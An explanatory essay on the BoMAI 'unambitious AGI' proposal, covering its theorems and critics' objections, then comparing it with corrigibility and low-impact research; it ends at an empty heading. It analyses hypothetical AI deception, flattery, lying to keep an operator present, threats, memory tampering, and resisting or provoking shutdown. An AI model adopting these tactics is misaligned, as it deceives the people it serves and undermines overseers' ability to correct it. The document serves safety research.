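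Theorem 2 states that BoMAI's chosen model eventually predicts correctly what would happen in an episode if the mentor were in charge, and Theorem 3 states the same for BoMAI's own reward-maximising policy. It follows that, in the limit, BoMAI's expected reward is at least as high as the mentor's would be, which is Theorem 4. BoMAI picks the policy with the highest expected reward in its model, so in that model its policy does at least as well as the mentor's. As the model's estimates for both policies approach the truth, any real shortfall shrinks to zero. For example, if the mentor would earn 12 in an episode and each estimate is off by at most 0.1, the model puts the mentor's policy at 11.9 or more and BoMAI's at least as high, so BoMAI really earns 11.8 or more.

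Cohen and colleagues call this human-level intelligence, meaning that BoMAI gets at least as much reward from the operator as the mentor does, by whatever means. They speculate that it would do far better, because it would draw every available inference from what it observes. BoMAI cannot tell how close it is to the limit, because it cannot calculate how large a prediction error is still possible at a given level of expected information gain.

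All these results also assume Prior Support, which means that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the hypotheses BoMAI considers. For the world, the set of all Turing machines of the kind described is large enough if a computer with a supply of random bits could in principle simulate everything that happens. With a set that large, no real computer could run BoMAI. Cohen and colleagues compare it to minimax, which gave a theoretical procedure for perfect play in games such as chess long before there were strong game-playing programs. Cohen acknowledged in the forum discussion that a practical approximation might lose the safety property, so researchers would have to examine each one separately.

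### Before the limit

Theorem 5 shows that BoMAI eventually becomes benign, but not by which episode. Until then, BoMAI could plan with a non-benign model. The proof also assumes that episodes continue indefinitely on a computer nobody has tampered with. The guarantee would therefore not help if BoMAI did something irreversible in an early episode.

In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Christiano remarked that safety in the limit is easier to achieve than Cohen made it sound, if one assumes that nothing goes irreversibly wrong in the meantime. The exchange that followed explained that to act on the memory model, BoMAI has to do something for which that model and the true one predict different results. The outcome is then evidence against the memory model, which BoMAI will abandon after enough failures. BoMAI would therefore try to tamper with its memory a finite number of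 times and then stop, even without a special prior. On this argument, an agent can be safe in the limit because it has already tried the dangerous things and found that they did not work.

Cohen answered that he had deliberately looked for a proof that doesn't require dangerous behaviour along the way. His prior is meant to correct the model's predictions about tampering without BoMAI ever testing them. He added that the mentor could control all the early episodes, until the penalty had eliminated the memory models. After that, he argued, BoMAI would be dangerous only if it were confused about its own future, much like a self-driving car. His critic still objected that many other things could cause similar trouble to the memory cell, and that the theorem excludes them only because it is about the limit.

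Lemma 1 supports Cohen more strongly here than its wording suggests. Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, implies that the chance of ρ's likelihood *ever* reaching c times μ's is at most 1/c. With a small enough β, the models that use a lot of memory will therefore probably never have the highest posterior, even at the start. But BoMAI takes time to find an accurate model, and the Space Requirements Assumption covers only accurate models. BoMAI plans with small, crude models in its early episodes, and no theorem shows that these are harmless.

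Cohen and colleagues offer an informal argument about this period, which they admit is "hand-waving". BoMAI would soon learn that it gets no more reward once the door has opened early, and the mentor could drill this into it. It would learn this long before it knew enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. The argument is plausible for the crude models, but the lesson would not rule out the memory model, which also predicts no further reward after the door opens unless someone tampers with the cell. People would therefore be relying mainly on BoMAI's ignorance at this stage.

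Lowering β for safety would also prolong this stage. Dai raised a related problem with the 2019 version. If β is too low the agent is useless, and if it is too high the agent may be dangerous, so designers would have to find a suitable value without making a mistake. Dai knew of no argument that a value both safe and useful exists. Cohen suggested setting β conservatively low and, once BoMAI had made enough observations, excluding world-models that used less than a minimum amount of computation per episode. The minimum would rise with every episode until the agent performed at a human level. He thought small enough increases should be safe, assuming that a malign model takes longer to compute than the corresponding benign one by at least some constant factor.

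### Which objections the new prior answers

Some of the 2019 criticism concerned a prior that Cohen has since abandoned. That prior penalised a world-model for the time it took to compute each episode and for the length of the shortest program that could write out the model's description, but not for the time that program took to run.

Christiano pointed out how a model could exploit the omission. Suppose that simulating the operator for an episode takes at least 10^15 steps. Even with β as high as 0.999 per step, the penalty would divide the true model's weight by about e^(10^12). A rival program could compute the correct predictions for the first N episodes in advance, for every possible sequence of actions, and write out a model that looks them up. This would add only a few bits to the program and avoid almost all of the penalty. Christiano estimated that the trick would work until N exceeded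 a value of the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function, so the time penalty would have no practical effect. Cohen accepted this, awarded him $90 and changed the prior in May 2019, before replacing it with the memory-based one in the 2020 paper.

The 2020 prior lets a machine compute without limit between episodes, but a lookup table stored on tape helps during an episode only if it fits on the short tape, where each cell used reduces the prior by a factor of β. A Turing machine can also store information in its finite set of internal states, if it has enough of them. The count of cells did not include these states, so a memory-tampering model could have done its extra work there and used no more tape than μ, which would have made the Space Requirements Assumption false.

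Cohen and colleagues closed this gap in the 2021 journal version. Doubling the number of states, S, provides as much memory as adding one cell, so they redefined the space a model uses as

Space(ν) = ℓ + log₂ S

They also specified the rest of the prior:

w(ν) ∝ β^Space(ν) / (S² · N_S)

Here N_S is the number of machines with S states. A lookup table for many episodes needs a great many states, so it shares its weight with a vast number of other machines. Fully specifying the prior also allowed a proof that BoMAI's initial uncertainty is finite, which Theorem 1 requires and the 2020 paper had assumed. The Space Requirements Assumption has the same wording but uses the new measure of space. Theorem 5 and the data from the ten Gym environments are unchanged.

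### Agents inside a world-model

Cohen paid his largest prize, $120, for an objection from Dai that is harder to answer with a new prior. A world-model can be any program, including one that simulates a simple universe with its own laws of physics. If the program runs long enough, intelligent beings might evolve there. They might realise that something in their universe serves as an output, and that an agent in a richer universe is using it to make predictions. They would then have a reason to predict BoMAI's observations very well for a long time, so that BoMAI came to rely on their model. They could later change the predictions, at a moment of their choosing, so that BoMAI printed something that manipulated the operator and helped the beings gain control of our universe.

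Dai argued that such a model could beat a straightforward one because it might be shorter. A fast and accurate method for predicting a human being could take a huge number of bits to write down, whereas describing a universe whose inhabitants would discover the method might take few. He compared this to a robot stranded on a planet without technology. The shortest program that gets it to another star is probably a general intelligence with a reason to leave, rather than a list of every step of the journey. Christiano, in a similar argument for which Cohen awarded him $35, said that once the simulated beings had worked out our physics, they could derive good approximations by reasoning, so the program would not have to contain them.

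Cohen replied that a model that directly used the beings' method of predicting BoMAI's observations would be faster than one that first simulated a civilisation choosing that method. He added that a model that predicts well should be simpler than one that predicts well and then turns on its user, and that because BoMAI plans with a single model, several such civilisations could not combine their weights as they could in a weighted average. Another reply in the thread was that the beings would lose weight with each false prediction and so could cause trouble only a finite number of times, but Dai noted that once might be enough. Cohen estimated perhaps a one in five chance that such beings would dominate at some finite time, called that very high for practical purposes, and conceded the point.

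Dai worried partly that an ordinary computer may need exponential time to simulate quantum physics, which would handicap the true model under a time penalty. The 2020 prior penalises memory instead, which largely removes this handicap, because a slow simulation of a quantum system can run in a modest amount of memory. But the change also removes Cohen's argument from speed. A simulated civilisation can now run between episodes, with unlimited time and tape, without penalty. It can spend that time designing a predictor that needs as few cells as possible, and the prior gives more weight to such predictors.

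Another commenter described a model that could steer BoMAI without making a prediction that turned out to be false. The model predicts the correct reward for whatever the mentor might do and for one text that would earn at least as much, and it predicts zero for everything else. BoMAI prints the text, receives the predicted reward, and has no reason to trust the model less. Cohen answered that if the model selects the text for its effects outside the room, the model's rewards depend on outside events, and his assumption about wasted computation rules it out. If the model selects the text on other grounds, the model is benign. The commenter accepted this.

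The answer is less convincing for the two-phase machine. Simulated beings could choose the text between episodes, on the unlimited tape, and copy only that text to the short tape. During the episode, the model's rewards would depend on what the operator enters and on a forecast made before the episode, but not on any outside event that BoMAI's actions cause. Such a model seems to satisfy the definition of "benign", even though the simulated beings chose BoMAI's words for their effects outside the room.

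## What can still happen to the operator

During an episode, BoMAI's text can affect its reward only through the operator, who reads the text, forms an opinion and types a number. Nothing in the outside world can raise that reward before the episode ends, so all of BoMAI's planning is aimed at influencing her.

The agent can get a high number by doing the task well or by operator manipulation, which means changing the operator's beliefs or state of mind so that she types a high number whatever the quality of the work. A reward maximiser picks whichever yields more reward. This was the core of Dai's objection to the word "benign", and in his reply in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* Cohen agreed that there is "no guarantee about what happens to the operator".

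Another commenter thought that a capable BoMAI would manipulate the operator whenever it expected an honest answer to earn less than the full reward of 1. That would be true if manipulation never failed. Suppose instead that manipulation earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if the operator notices. If an honest answer would earn 0.8, manipulation is the better choice only if it works more than 80% of the time. If the question is so hard that the best honest answer would earn 0.1, manipulation only has to work more than 10% of the time. People would presumably want such an agent for their hardest questions, where it has the most to gain from manipulation. The commenter concluded that the design cannot solve any problem harder than hacking the operator. Cohen replied that he expected hacking the operator to be pretty hard compared with other tasks, though neither offered evidence.

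### Convincing answers

The agent can still mislead the operator. Cohen and colleagues write that BoMAI has an incentive to provide a convincing solution, but an incentive to be correct only to the extent that the operator can recognise a correct solution. If she asks for a proof and can check every line, the surest way to convince her is to give a valid one. If she asks for a plan to reform a pension system, she can judge whether the argument is coherent but not what will happen in thirty years. Mentioning a serious weakness in the plan would probably lower the score she gives, so the agent has a reason to leave it out unless she would notice the omission.

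Christiano thought the design's main problem in competing with less restricted systems was that it gives users answers that look good to a human but may not be good. He expected that anyone who relied on these answers in a complicated world, where other people had AI advisers with more freedom, would quickly fall behind. Cohen awarded him $20 for the point. Christiano's objection was about usefulness, but the same problem can harm the operator, who may leave the room more confident and less well informed than when she came in.

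### Keeping the operator in the room

Dai gave an example in which the agent has an incentive to lie. The operator describes some symptoms and asks whether she needs emergency medical treatment. The correct answer is "yes", but if BoMAI prints that, she will leave and it will get a reward of 0 for every remaining timestep, so it prints "no".

Suppose she asks just before the agent's fifth answer in an episode of 20 timesteps, and gives 0.7 for every answer, including this one. If the agent answers "yes", its total is 5 × 0.7 = 3.5. If it answers "no" and she believes it and stays to the end, its total is 20 × 0.7 = 14. Even if she collapses after three more timesteps, the agent gets 8 × 0.7 = 5.6, still more than it would get for the truth. If she had asked just before the last answer, answering "yes" would not have lowered the agent's total.

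Dai thought this was perhaps not a big deal in itself, but offered it as a counterexample to the claim that BoMAI, even if it became omniscient, "would continue to accomplish whatever task we wanted". Cohen conceded that he had been "a bit sloppy", since the operator can only reward what she can judge before she leaves, such as whether an answer sounds plausible. He thought this covered Dai's example, but it explains only why a false answer can succeed, not why the agent would prefer one. On most questions that the operator can't check, BoMAI is indifferent between a truth and an equally plausible falsehood. In Dai's example it prefers the falsehood, because the truth would make her leave. The published paper still contains the claim about "whatever task we wanted".

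The same incentive applies when nobody is ill. The agent could hand over a result in instalments, always promising the important part in the next message, or it could make the operator afraid of what is outside. The episode's time limit caps how long this can go on, but it doesn't affect what the agent does to make her stay until then.

Dai suggested letting the operator enter a single total reward whenever she liked, or several numbers of which only the last would count. BoMAI works out its policy for the whole episode at the start, so she doesn't need to enter a reward at every timestep. Cohen agreed that she could give a single reward, which would end the episode. The agent would lose nothing if she left afterwards, and it would have no reason to prolong the conversation for its own sake.

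Dai said that a single reward would only partly solve the medical case. An operator who learns that she needs urgent treatment might leave without typing a number. The agent would also still gain by keeping her until she was convinced. If only the last number counted, it might have an incentive to hurry her out after a high score, before she changed her mind. Nor would a single reward reduce the incentive to get a high number by manipulation. In the published design, Cohen and colleagues kept a reward at every timestep and the rule that an early exit sets the remaining rewards to 0.

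### Flattery and persuasive worldviews

Cohen asked Dai how likely it was that hypnosis, or something like it, would be the best way for BoMAI to get reward. Dai put the probability above 0.9, provided that the episode allowed enough exchanges and long enough answers.

He worried less about hypnosis than about ordinary conversation. The agent might persuade the operator of a worldview in which she ought to be very generous to it. Or it might give her a series of answers that feel extremely insightful and prompt her to ask more questions like them. In both cases she would give high rewards willingly, and might well believe she was judging the answers on their merits.

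Current language models already flatter users, though more crudely. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) classifies this as a form of deception called sycophancy, in which a system puts the user's approval above accuracy. BoMAI pursues only a user's approval, so one would expect it to flatter too, and to plan its flattery much better.

False insight is harder to guard against than flattery. An operator can learn to distrust compliments, but a good answer to a hard question should feel insightful, so if she distrusts that feeling, she will also distrust good answers. Dai suggested limiting the number of exchanges and the length of each answer. This would give the agent less opportunity to manipulate her, but it would also rule out questions that need a long explanation.

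Cohen accepted that there might be pressure towards making the operator "devoted" to BoMAI, but he disputed how much harm a devoted operator could do after she left. Neither man cited any measurement of how well machines persuade people, so both were guessing about how easily such an agent could make an operator devoted.

### Threats

Cohen and colleagues take threats more seriously than deception. BoMAI could try to blackmail the operator by threatening some disaster in the outside world unless she gives it a high reward. Because it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no incentive to disarm the threat once she had complied.

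They give two reasons for thinking this is not extremely dangerous. First, the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who would have to carry out the threat for it, knowingly or not, after leaving the room. She can therefore prevent the disaster by doing nothing, which makes the threat hard to believe. Second, a threat of existential catastrophe is probably not the most credible one available.

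The argument about doing nothing works best when the operator knows which of her actions would cause the harm. If the agent could use her without her knowing, she might have to ignore everything she had read, including anything useful, and avoid mentioning it to anyone. The argument also assumes that she reasons calmly. If a threat frightens her into typing a 1, BoMAI collects its reward whether or not the threat was a bluff. A calm operator has a stronger reply than doing nothing, because she can press the button and reduce the rest of the agent's rewards to 0. That gives BoMAI a reason not to threaten an operator who would do this.

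The point about credibility makes only the largest threats less likely. Threats against the operator's family or reputation remain possible, and they may be easier to believe and would be just as unpleasant for her. Both of the paper's reasons are about danger to the world, so neither shows that the operator is safe from intimidation.

### Survival, beliefs, autonomy and wellbeing

The safety theorem concerns only what the agent might gain from events outside the room, so its relevance depends on what the operator wants to protect.

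The operator's survival has some indirect protection, because she is usually more useful to the agent alive and typing than dead, at least until the last reward. After that, her survival makes no difference to it, and the medical example shows that it may gain from putting her life at risk even earlier. The room is also dangerous, because it blows up if the surrounding vacuum fails. Cohen and colleagues judge this risk to be much smaller than a coal miner's or an astronaut's, but they give no figures, and their comparison does not cover an operator whom the agent has talked into breaking the glass.

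Her beliefs have no protection. Changing them is the agent's most direct means of getting reward, and the theorem places no limit on it.

Autonomy here means that the operator decides for her own reasons what score to give, whether to stay and what to do afterwards. A benign agent has a strong incentive to control the score and, under the published rules, the length of her stay, but no incentive to control what she does afterwards. Her later decisions may still suffer, because she leaves with any beliefs the agent has given her.

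The operator's wellbeing could improve or suffer, depending on how the agent gets its reward. It might charm her and give her the most enjoyable conversation of her life, or frighten her and leave her traumatised. The guarantee therefore covers none of the four. It excludes only one motive for harming her, which is using her to affect things outside the room.

BoMAI might also simulate minds that suffer. A commenter called cousin_it asked how BoMAI would know to avoid simulations that contained a great deal of suffering. Cohen replied that "it does not", and that someone would have to add this feature. If simulated minds can have experiences, a sufficiently accurate world-model of a frightened operator might itself be a frightened mind. BoMAI considers a vast number of world-models, and the definition of "benign" doesn't restrict what happens inside them.

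### The argument that the agent is not existentially dangerous

Cohen's case for the design did not depend on the operator's safety. He held that whatever BoMAI did to her, it would be very unlikely to destroy humanity or its prospects. The argument, which he made partly in the thread and partly in the paper, has three steps:

1. A benign agent chooses its text only for the reward it brings within the episode, so any harm outside the room is a side effect.
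2. Side effects are rarely catastrophic, because the agent has not searched for them.
3. People will therefore survive the agent's failures, and they can find and fix them by trial and error.

Once the agent has become benign, any harm it causes outside the room is by definition a side effect, but that harm could still be large. Cohen described the debate as being about side effects that *correlate* with what the agent pursues inside the room. He noted that the paper relies on one such correlation, since it assumes that an agent which satisfies its operators will also bring about technological progress. If satisfying an operator can reliably produce large benefits that the agent never sought, it might also produce large unintended harms.

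Cohen expected otherwise because, as a general rule, surprising outcomes rarely happen unless an optimiser is searching hard for them. He called this a default to hold before looking closer. It fits many ordinary harms. One commenter imagined an agent that recommends building wind farms everywhere, which kill so many birds that pests multiply. That would be bad advice, but people could see the damage and stop building.

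#### Persuasive ideas

Dai's main example was harder to dismiss. The agent might win the operator over with a worldview, or with a series of seeming insights, that she then wants to share. She leaves the room and spreads ideas that are bad but extremely persuasive. Dai feared that these ideas, even if they did not lead her to take over the world or cause human extinction, which he did not expect, could drastically curtail humanity's potential. That counts as an existential risk under the usual definition. For example, a good long-term future might require that the people who control it have correctly solved certain moral and philosophical problems, and the ideas might prevent this. Cohen awarded Dai $40 for describing a plausible dangerous side effect.

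Cohen replied that most people with an unusual motive can't do anything on that scale, and that BoMAI has no incentive to give its operator the necessary skills. He restated the danger as a contagious idea that entrenches absurd values in enough powerful people to rule out even a satisfactory future. He and Dai agreed that a superintelligence that tried to spread such an idea would probably succeed. They disagreed about how likely a superintelligence was to do so by accident while only trying to get one person in a closed box to love it.

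Cohen suggested that history might help to answer this, and said that Christianity was neither contagious enough nor incompatible enough with a good future to qualify. The comparison partly supports him, because a religion that lasts for centuries has competed with others for followers, so its ideas have had to spread, whereas BoMAI's text has to work on only one reader. The text might depend so much on her particular history and weaknesses that it would not persuade her friends. But the comparison is limited, because no religion had an author who could plan a conversation as well as BoMAI could. BoMAI also meets operators repeatedly, and an argument that works on many of them would be useful to it in later episodes even though it never tried to make the argument spread. A worldview in which everyone ought to be generous to the machine would give the operator an obvious reason to pass it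 on.

Cohen also compared the situation to the first nuclear reaction. He wrote that it produced an unprecedented temperature in the atmosphere, and people were right to wonder whether the air would ignite. Similarly, he wrote, a generally intelligent agent will probably produce unprecedented mental states in people, and it would be right to wonder whether those could cause a catastrophe. He asked Dai whether this was the worry, given that the agent does not select mental states for their effects on the outside world. Dai answered that his concern was more specific.

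The comparison makes the danger seem more remote and easier to check in advance than it may be. Physicists could use known laws to estimate whether the air would burn, but nobody has comparable laws for what a new belief will do to the person who holds it and everyone she talks to. The agent also deliberately tries to put the operator in a mental state that makes her generous. The later consequences are accidental, but they may depend closely on the same features of the idea that made her generous.

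#### The case for trial and error

Cohen and colleagues call deception of the operator "not a dangerous failure mode" and conclude that people can tinker with the system until it works, as they do with current AI systems. They add that tinkering does not solve existentially dangerous failures, so the case for it depends on the claim that side effects are rarely catastrophic.

In a scenario the paper describes, people discover that a convincing solution from BoMAI was faulty and learn more about the problem in the process. A team of operators then judges another proposal. In the next episode, the operators ask BoMAI to make the strongest case against that proposal. If the case persuades them, they will be more competent judges of the next proposal, and so on.

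Dai pointed out that the agent also chooses the argument against a proposal because it sounds good. The team would need another episode to hear the case against that argument, then another to hear the case against that one. If every claim had three possible rebuttals and the team followed them five levels down, it would have to examine 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 rebuttals. Cohen acknowledged that the number of episodes grows exponentially. He hoped that operators would become better at dismissing bad reasoning than good reasoning, so that correct reasoning would become a useful way for BoMAI to seem convincing. Dai thought it equally possible that people have many weak spots and that the agent would keep finding new ones. He saw no way to tell which was true without a superintelligent AI to test.

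Trial and error also requires someone to notice the error. A cancer treatment that doesn't work will fail in the laboratory, whatever the researcher thought of it in the room, but there is no such test for a mistaken moral outlook, and the person who has adopted it will probably report that the session went well. The procedure is therefore most convincing for technical proposals and least convincing for Dai's case. Other people could watch the operator for signs of manipulation, as Cohen proposed, but this would work only if they could recognise them.

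Dai argued that repeated fixing would increase the danger even if people noticed every case. Suppose that some of the ways to hack the operator's mind would be existentially catastrophic. If the agent hacks the operator, people could abandon the design for an entirely different one, or they could block that particular hack and try again, repeating this until the agent gives a useful answer. The second plan is more likely to end in catastrophe because each repetition gives the agent another chance to find a catastrophic hack.

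To see the size of the effect, take 100 possible hacks, two of them catastrophic, and suppose that the agent uses one at random each time and that people then block it. The chance of catastrophe is 2% on the first attempt. Over ten attempts it is

1 − (90 × 89) / (100 × 99) ≈ 19%

and over fifty it is about 75%. If only one hack in a billion were catastrophic, ten attempts would carry a risk of about one in a hundred million.

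Cohen told Dai that the claim did not seem right to him. He repeated his view that hacking the operator for reward is not very risky for the world, because the agent is not searching for a catastrophe. If he is right, only a tiny share of hacks would be catastrophic, but that does not refute Dai's comparison between the two plans. The risk does rise with every attempt, unless each repair blocks so many related hacks that later attempts become safer. Whether the rise matters depends on the share of hacks that are catastrophic, and neither of them had an estimate of it. Cohen invited others to weigh in, and he later wrote that he and Dai never quite agreed on whether tinkering was safe.

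## How benign agents differ from corrigible and low-impact agents

Dai's objections concerned how a benign agent treats its operator and how far its influence might spread after she goes home. Other researchers have tried to restrict each of these directly. A corrigible agent lets the people in charge correct it or shut it down, and doesn't undermine their ability to do so. A low-impact agent leaves the world close to how it would have been if the agent had not acted.

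Benign, corrigible and low-impact agents are all meant not to take over the world, but each property restricts something different. Being benign restricts an agent's reasons for acting on the outside world, being corrigible restricts how it behaves towards the people in charge, and being low-impact restricts the size of its effects. An agent can have any one of these properties without the other two.

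### What a corrigible agent has to do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, start from a consequence of instrumental convergence. An agent that maximises a utility function U has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal. This holds even if the agent works out that its programmers meant to give it a different function, U*, because switching to U* would be a bad outcome as judged by U. The agent may therefore deceive the programmers, or act as if it had U* until nobody can correct it.

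They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, which includes at least four things:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even when it modifies itself, and creates new agents only if those are corrigible too.

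BoMAI meets the first condition between episodes. It would have no reason to resist if the programmers rewrote or scrapped it then, because it ignores all later rewards. During an episode, however, it has a reason to stop the operator from pressing the button that opens the door, and it may have a reason to deceive her. If BoMAI somehow learned that a pressure sensor in the walls had failed, it would report the fault only if doing so raised its reward.

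The fourth condition matters because Cohen wrote in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that he would ask BoMAI how to make a safe "unbounded" artificial general intelligence, and in the next episode ask why that design would fail. BoMAI would describe whichever design seemed most convincing to the operator. If somebody then built it, the resulting machine might resist every attempt at correction, even though BoMAI itself was benign.

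Soares and colleagues think that subtracting a penalty from an agent's utility whenever it deceives someone is generally an unsatisfactory way to make it corrigible. An agent that pursues U while its programmers want U* still gains by making them believe that the two are the same. The penalty therefore gives it a reason to look for ways of influencing their beliefs that the formal definition of deception doesn't cover. Automated searches do find solutions that nobody thought of. Soares and colleagues cite an experiment in which a genetic algorithm that was supposed to design an oscillator used the tracks on a circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers.

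They argue that a system that searches for a loophole is already flawed, even if the search fails. If a toaster design is going to burn the bread, adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil is the wrong remedy. They want to understand how to build an agent that never has an incentive to deceive.

BoMAI is close to this ideal with respect to the outside world, because once its world-model is benign, a search would find no useful interventions outside the room. Inside the room, however, it still searches for whatever text will make the operator type a high number, even if that text is deceptive. Soares and colleagues warn against this kind of search.

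### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues study a simple case of corrigibility, an agent with a shutdown button. They want a utility function that makes the agent shut down when someone presses the button, but gives it no incentive to prevent or cause the press. The agent should pursue its normal goal until the button is pressed, and should build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.

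In this model, the agent takes one action, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent takes a second action. Under the simplest utility function, the agent gets its normal utility, U_N, if the button isn't pressed. If it is pressed, the agent gets a fixed amount c for shutting down and less for anything else. The agent's behavior therefore depends on the size of c.

Suppose the agent expects a normal utility of 10 and a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. For a cost of 1, it could mislead them into thinking all is well, which would reduce the chance to 10%. For the same cost, it could alarm them, which would raise the chance to 90%. Its expected utilities are as follows:

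| Utility of shutting down (c) | Act normally | Reassure the programmers | Alarm the programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If c is 2, the agent misleads the programmers to avoid shutdown, and if c is 20, it alarms them into shutting it down, perhaps by doing real harm. It acts normally only if c is between 7.75 and 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove the general version of this result and suggest setting c to the highest normal utility the agent could get without a shutdown, which here is 10. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that such results follow from maximising expected utility, not from any special feature of shutdown.

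With BoMAI's exit button, c is too low because every timestep after an early exit brings a reward of 0. In Dai's medical example, telling the truth therefore reduces the agent's total reward by 15 × 0.7 = 10.5. If the computer gave the agent 0.7 for each of those 15 timesteps, telling the truth and lying would both bring a total of 14, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the lie. The computer could do this before the door opened, so the change would not give the agent any interest in the outside world.

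But the credit would have to match what the agent expected to earn. If the remaining questions were so hard that it expected only 0.3 for each answer, a credit of 0.7 would give it a reason to drive the operator out of the room. Even the right credit would not stop it from lying to her for a better score while she stayed.

Researchers call this approach utility indifference, because the agent is indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. It removes the agent's motive to interfere with the button but gives it no motive to keep the button working. An indifferent agent need not maintain equipment useful only during a shutdown, or check that it has received the right instruction, so it can fail the third condition for corrigibility. Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all their requirements.

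Another approach is to make the agent uncertain about what people want, so that it treats their instructions as evidence. If a person reaches for the shutdown button, the agent learns that carrying on is probably a mistake and lets her press it. Soares and colleagues object that this works only if the programmers have correctly specified what the agent should be uncertain about. They imagine an agent that tries to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people.

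Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed scenarios in which a system learns a reward function from people, and showed that programmers' errors in describing the possible reward functions can remove its incentive to follow a shutdown command. The agent has a reason to obey only if the command gives it information about which actions are valuable. If every reward function the agent considers contains the same mistake, the command may give it no information that would make stopping worthwhile. This is a serious weakness because people most need a shutdown button when they have made such a mistake.

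### Broader versions of corrigibility

Christiano uses "corrigible" more broadly, for an AI system that helps people find out whether they built the right system, correct their mistakes, stay informed about what it does and remain in control of their resources. He expects a system that tries to do what its users want to be corrigible, because they would want it to be. He also expects a roughly corrigible system to help them make it more corrigible. This reasoning does not apply to BoMAI, which tries to get a high score from its operator. It will help her find its faults only if doing so raises the score she types, which is most likely when she can check the faults herself.

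Turner explains the value of corrigibility by what people remain able to achieve. For each goal P that they might have, let V_P(off) be how well they could do at P with the AI off, and V_P(on) how well they could do with it on. The AI is "non-obstructive" for a set of goals if, for every P in the set,

V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off)

An AI that covers a valley with forest regardless of what anyone says helps people who want a forest and obstructs those who want farmland. An AI that plants whatever the residents choose also follows a single policy, but it may be non-obstructive for both goals because the outcome still depends on what people want.

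An AI can be corrigible or non-obstructive without being both. An AI that hid somewhere, made up for the little energy it used and later destroyed itself would obstruct almost nobody, even if nobody could correct it. An AI that never resisted correction could still obstruct people by acting too fast for them to correct it. Turner thinks that people who ask for corrigibility mostly want non-obstruction, and that literal corrigibility is a sensible way to get it because nobody can be sure in advance which AI systems are non-obstructive.

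His account also suggests a test for manipulation. If someone asks an AI which shoes to buy and ends up with blue ones no matter what she liked beforehand, the AI has probably manipulated her. It would be a clear case of manipulation if an operator typed a reward of 1 regardless of how good the answer was. The operator could also end up worse off than if she had never entered the room. If she would have found a good treatment by her own methods, but BoMAI persuades her to spend ten years on a bad one, it has obstructed her original goal.

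Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, has proposed making corrigibility the agent's only goal. If an agent also wants to cure cancer, that goal may conflict with obeying its programmers, and if it wants the cure strongly enough, it could refuse to stop. If its only aim is to keep its principal (the person it answers to) able to correct it, the agent has no such conflict. It would also have a reason to point out its own defects, unlike BoMAI or an indifferent agent.

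An agent of this kind would not be benign, because its goal concerns what the principal can do wherever she is. It could therefore have reasons to guard her, earn money for her or disable a machine that threatened her. The proposal relies on those actions helping her keep control of the agent. If the designers got the goal slightly wrong, the agent might still help her correct the mistake, but it would already be acting in the outside world when she discovered it.

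### Penalising impact

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, try to make a simple or even dangerous goal safe by limiting how much the AI changes the world. They give it the utility function

U = u − μR

Here u is the task, such as making paperclips, R measures the AI's impact, and μ sets how heavily that impact counts. The designers put an upper bound on u and make that bound fairly easy to approach. Otherwise the AI could accept any amount of impact in exchange for enough paperclips. They put no bound on R.

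The baseline is a world in which nobody ever manages to turn the AI on. To make this definite, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The world where the signal gets through should resemble the world where it is blocked. Designers whose signal failed would probably try again, so the AI would have to disregard those later attempts.

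Everything has some effect, so R has to pick out the effects that matter. One proposal is to describe the world by a huge number of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Each combination of values, V, is one cell in a vast grid of possible worlds. R is then the largest difference that the AI makes to the probability of any cell:

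R = max over V of | P(V | X) − P(V | not-X) |

The AI would have to leave all these quantities roughly as predictable as before, which should be hard to do while taking over the world.

Taken literally, though, the formula can miss enormous changes. Suppose the description consists of 1,000 independent quantities, each equally likely to be high or low, so every cell has a probability of 2^−1000. If the AI forces 500 of them to be high, the most probable cells have a probability of only 2^−500. R is therefore less than 2^−500, and the AI controls half the quantities with almost no penalty. Adding up the differences over all the cells would solve this particular problem, since the sum would be close to its maximum of 2. Armstrong and Levinstein say that other measures of the difference could replace the maximum.

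They also suggest checking how much it would matter to know whether the AI came on. The expected value should be nearly the same either way for a large set of utility functions, covering everything people might care about. Under another of their measures, based on detectability, an AI has a low impact if an ideal observer looking at the world decades later would need a great deal of evidence to tell that it had ever run.

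Measuring impact by changes in probability helps to avoid penalizing an AI for accidental effects. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The effect is large, but if nobody could have predicted it, the choice of breakfast barely changes the probability of either result in advance, so it should not count as a high impact. If the AI chose apricots because it knew they would elect Alice, the impact penalty R would be much larger.

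Armstrong and Levinstein also recommend a box, to hide the AI so that people do not change their behaviour just because they know it is running. Their penalty, not the box, is meant to contain the AI's influence. BoMAI's room, by contrast, has to delay every effect on the outside world until the agent has received its last reward.

Adding this penalty to BoMAI would break its guarantee. R depends on events in the world after the operator goes home, and the agent's text influences those events. An agent that counted R would therefore have a reason to steer them towards the baseline. If it expected the operator to tell a newspaper about its answer, it might word the answer so that she kept quiet. Her silence would then be an instrumental goal about the outside world, so the agent would not be benign.

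### Attainable utility preservation

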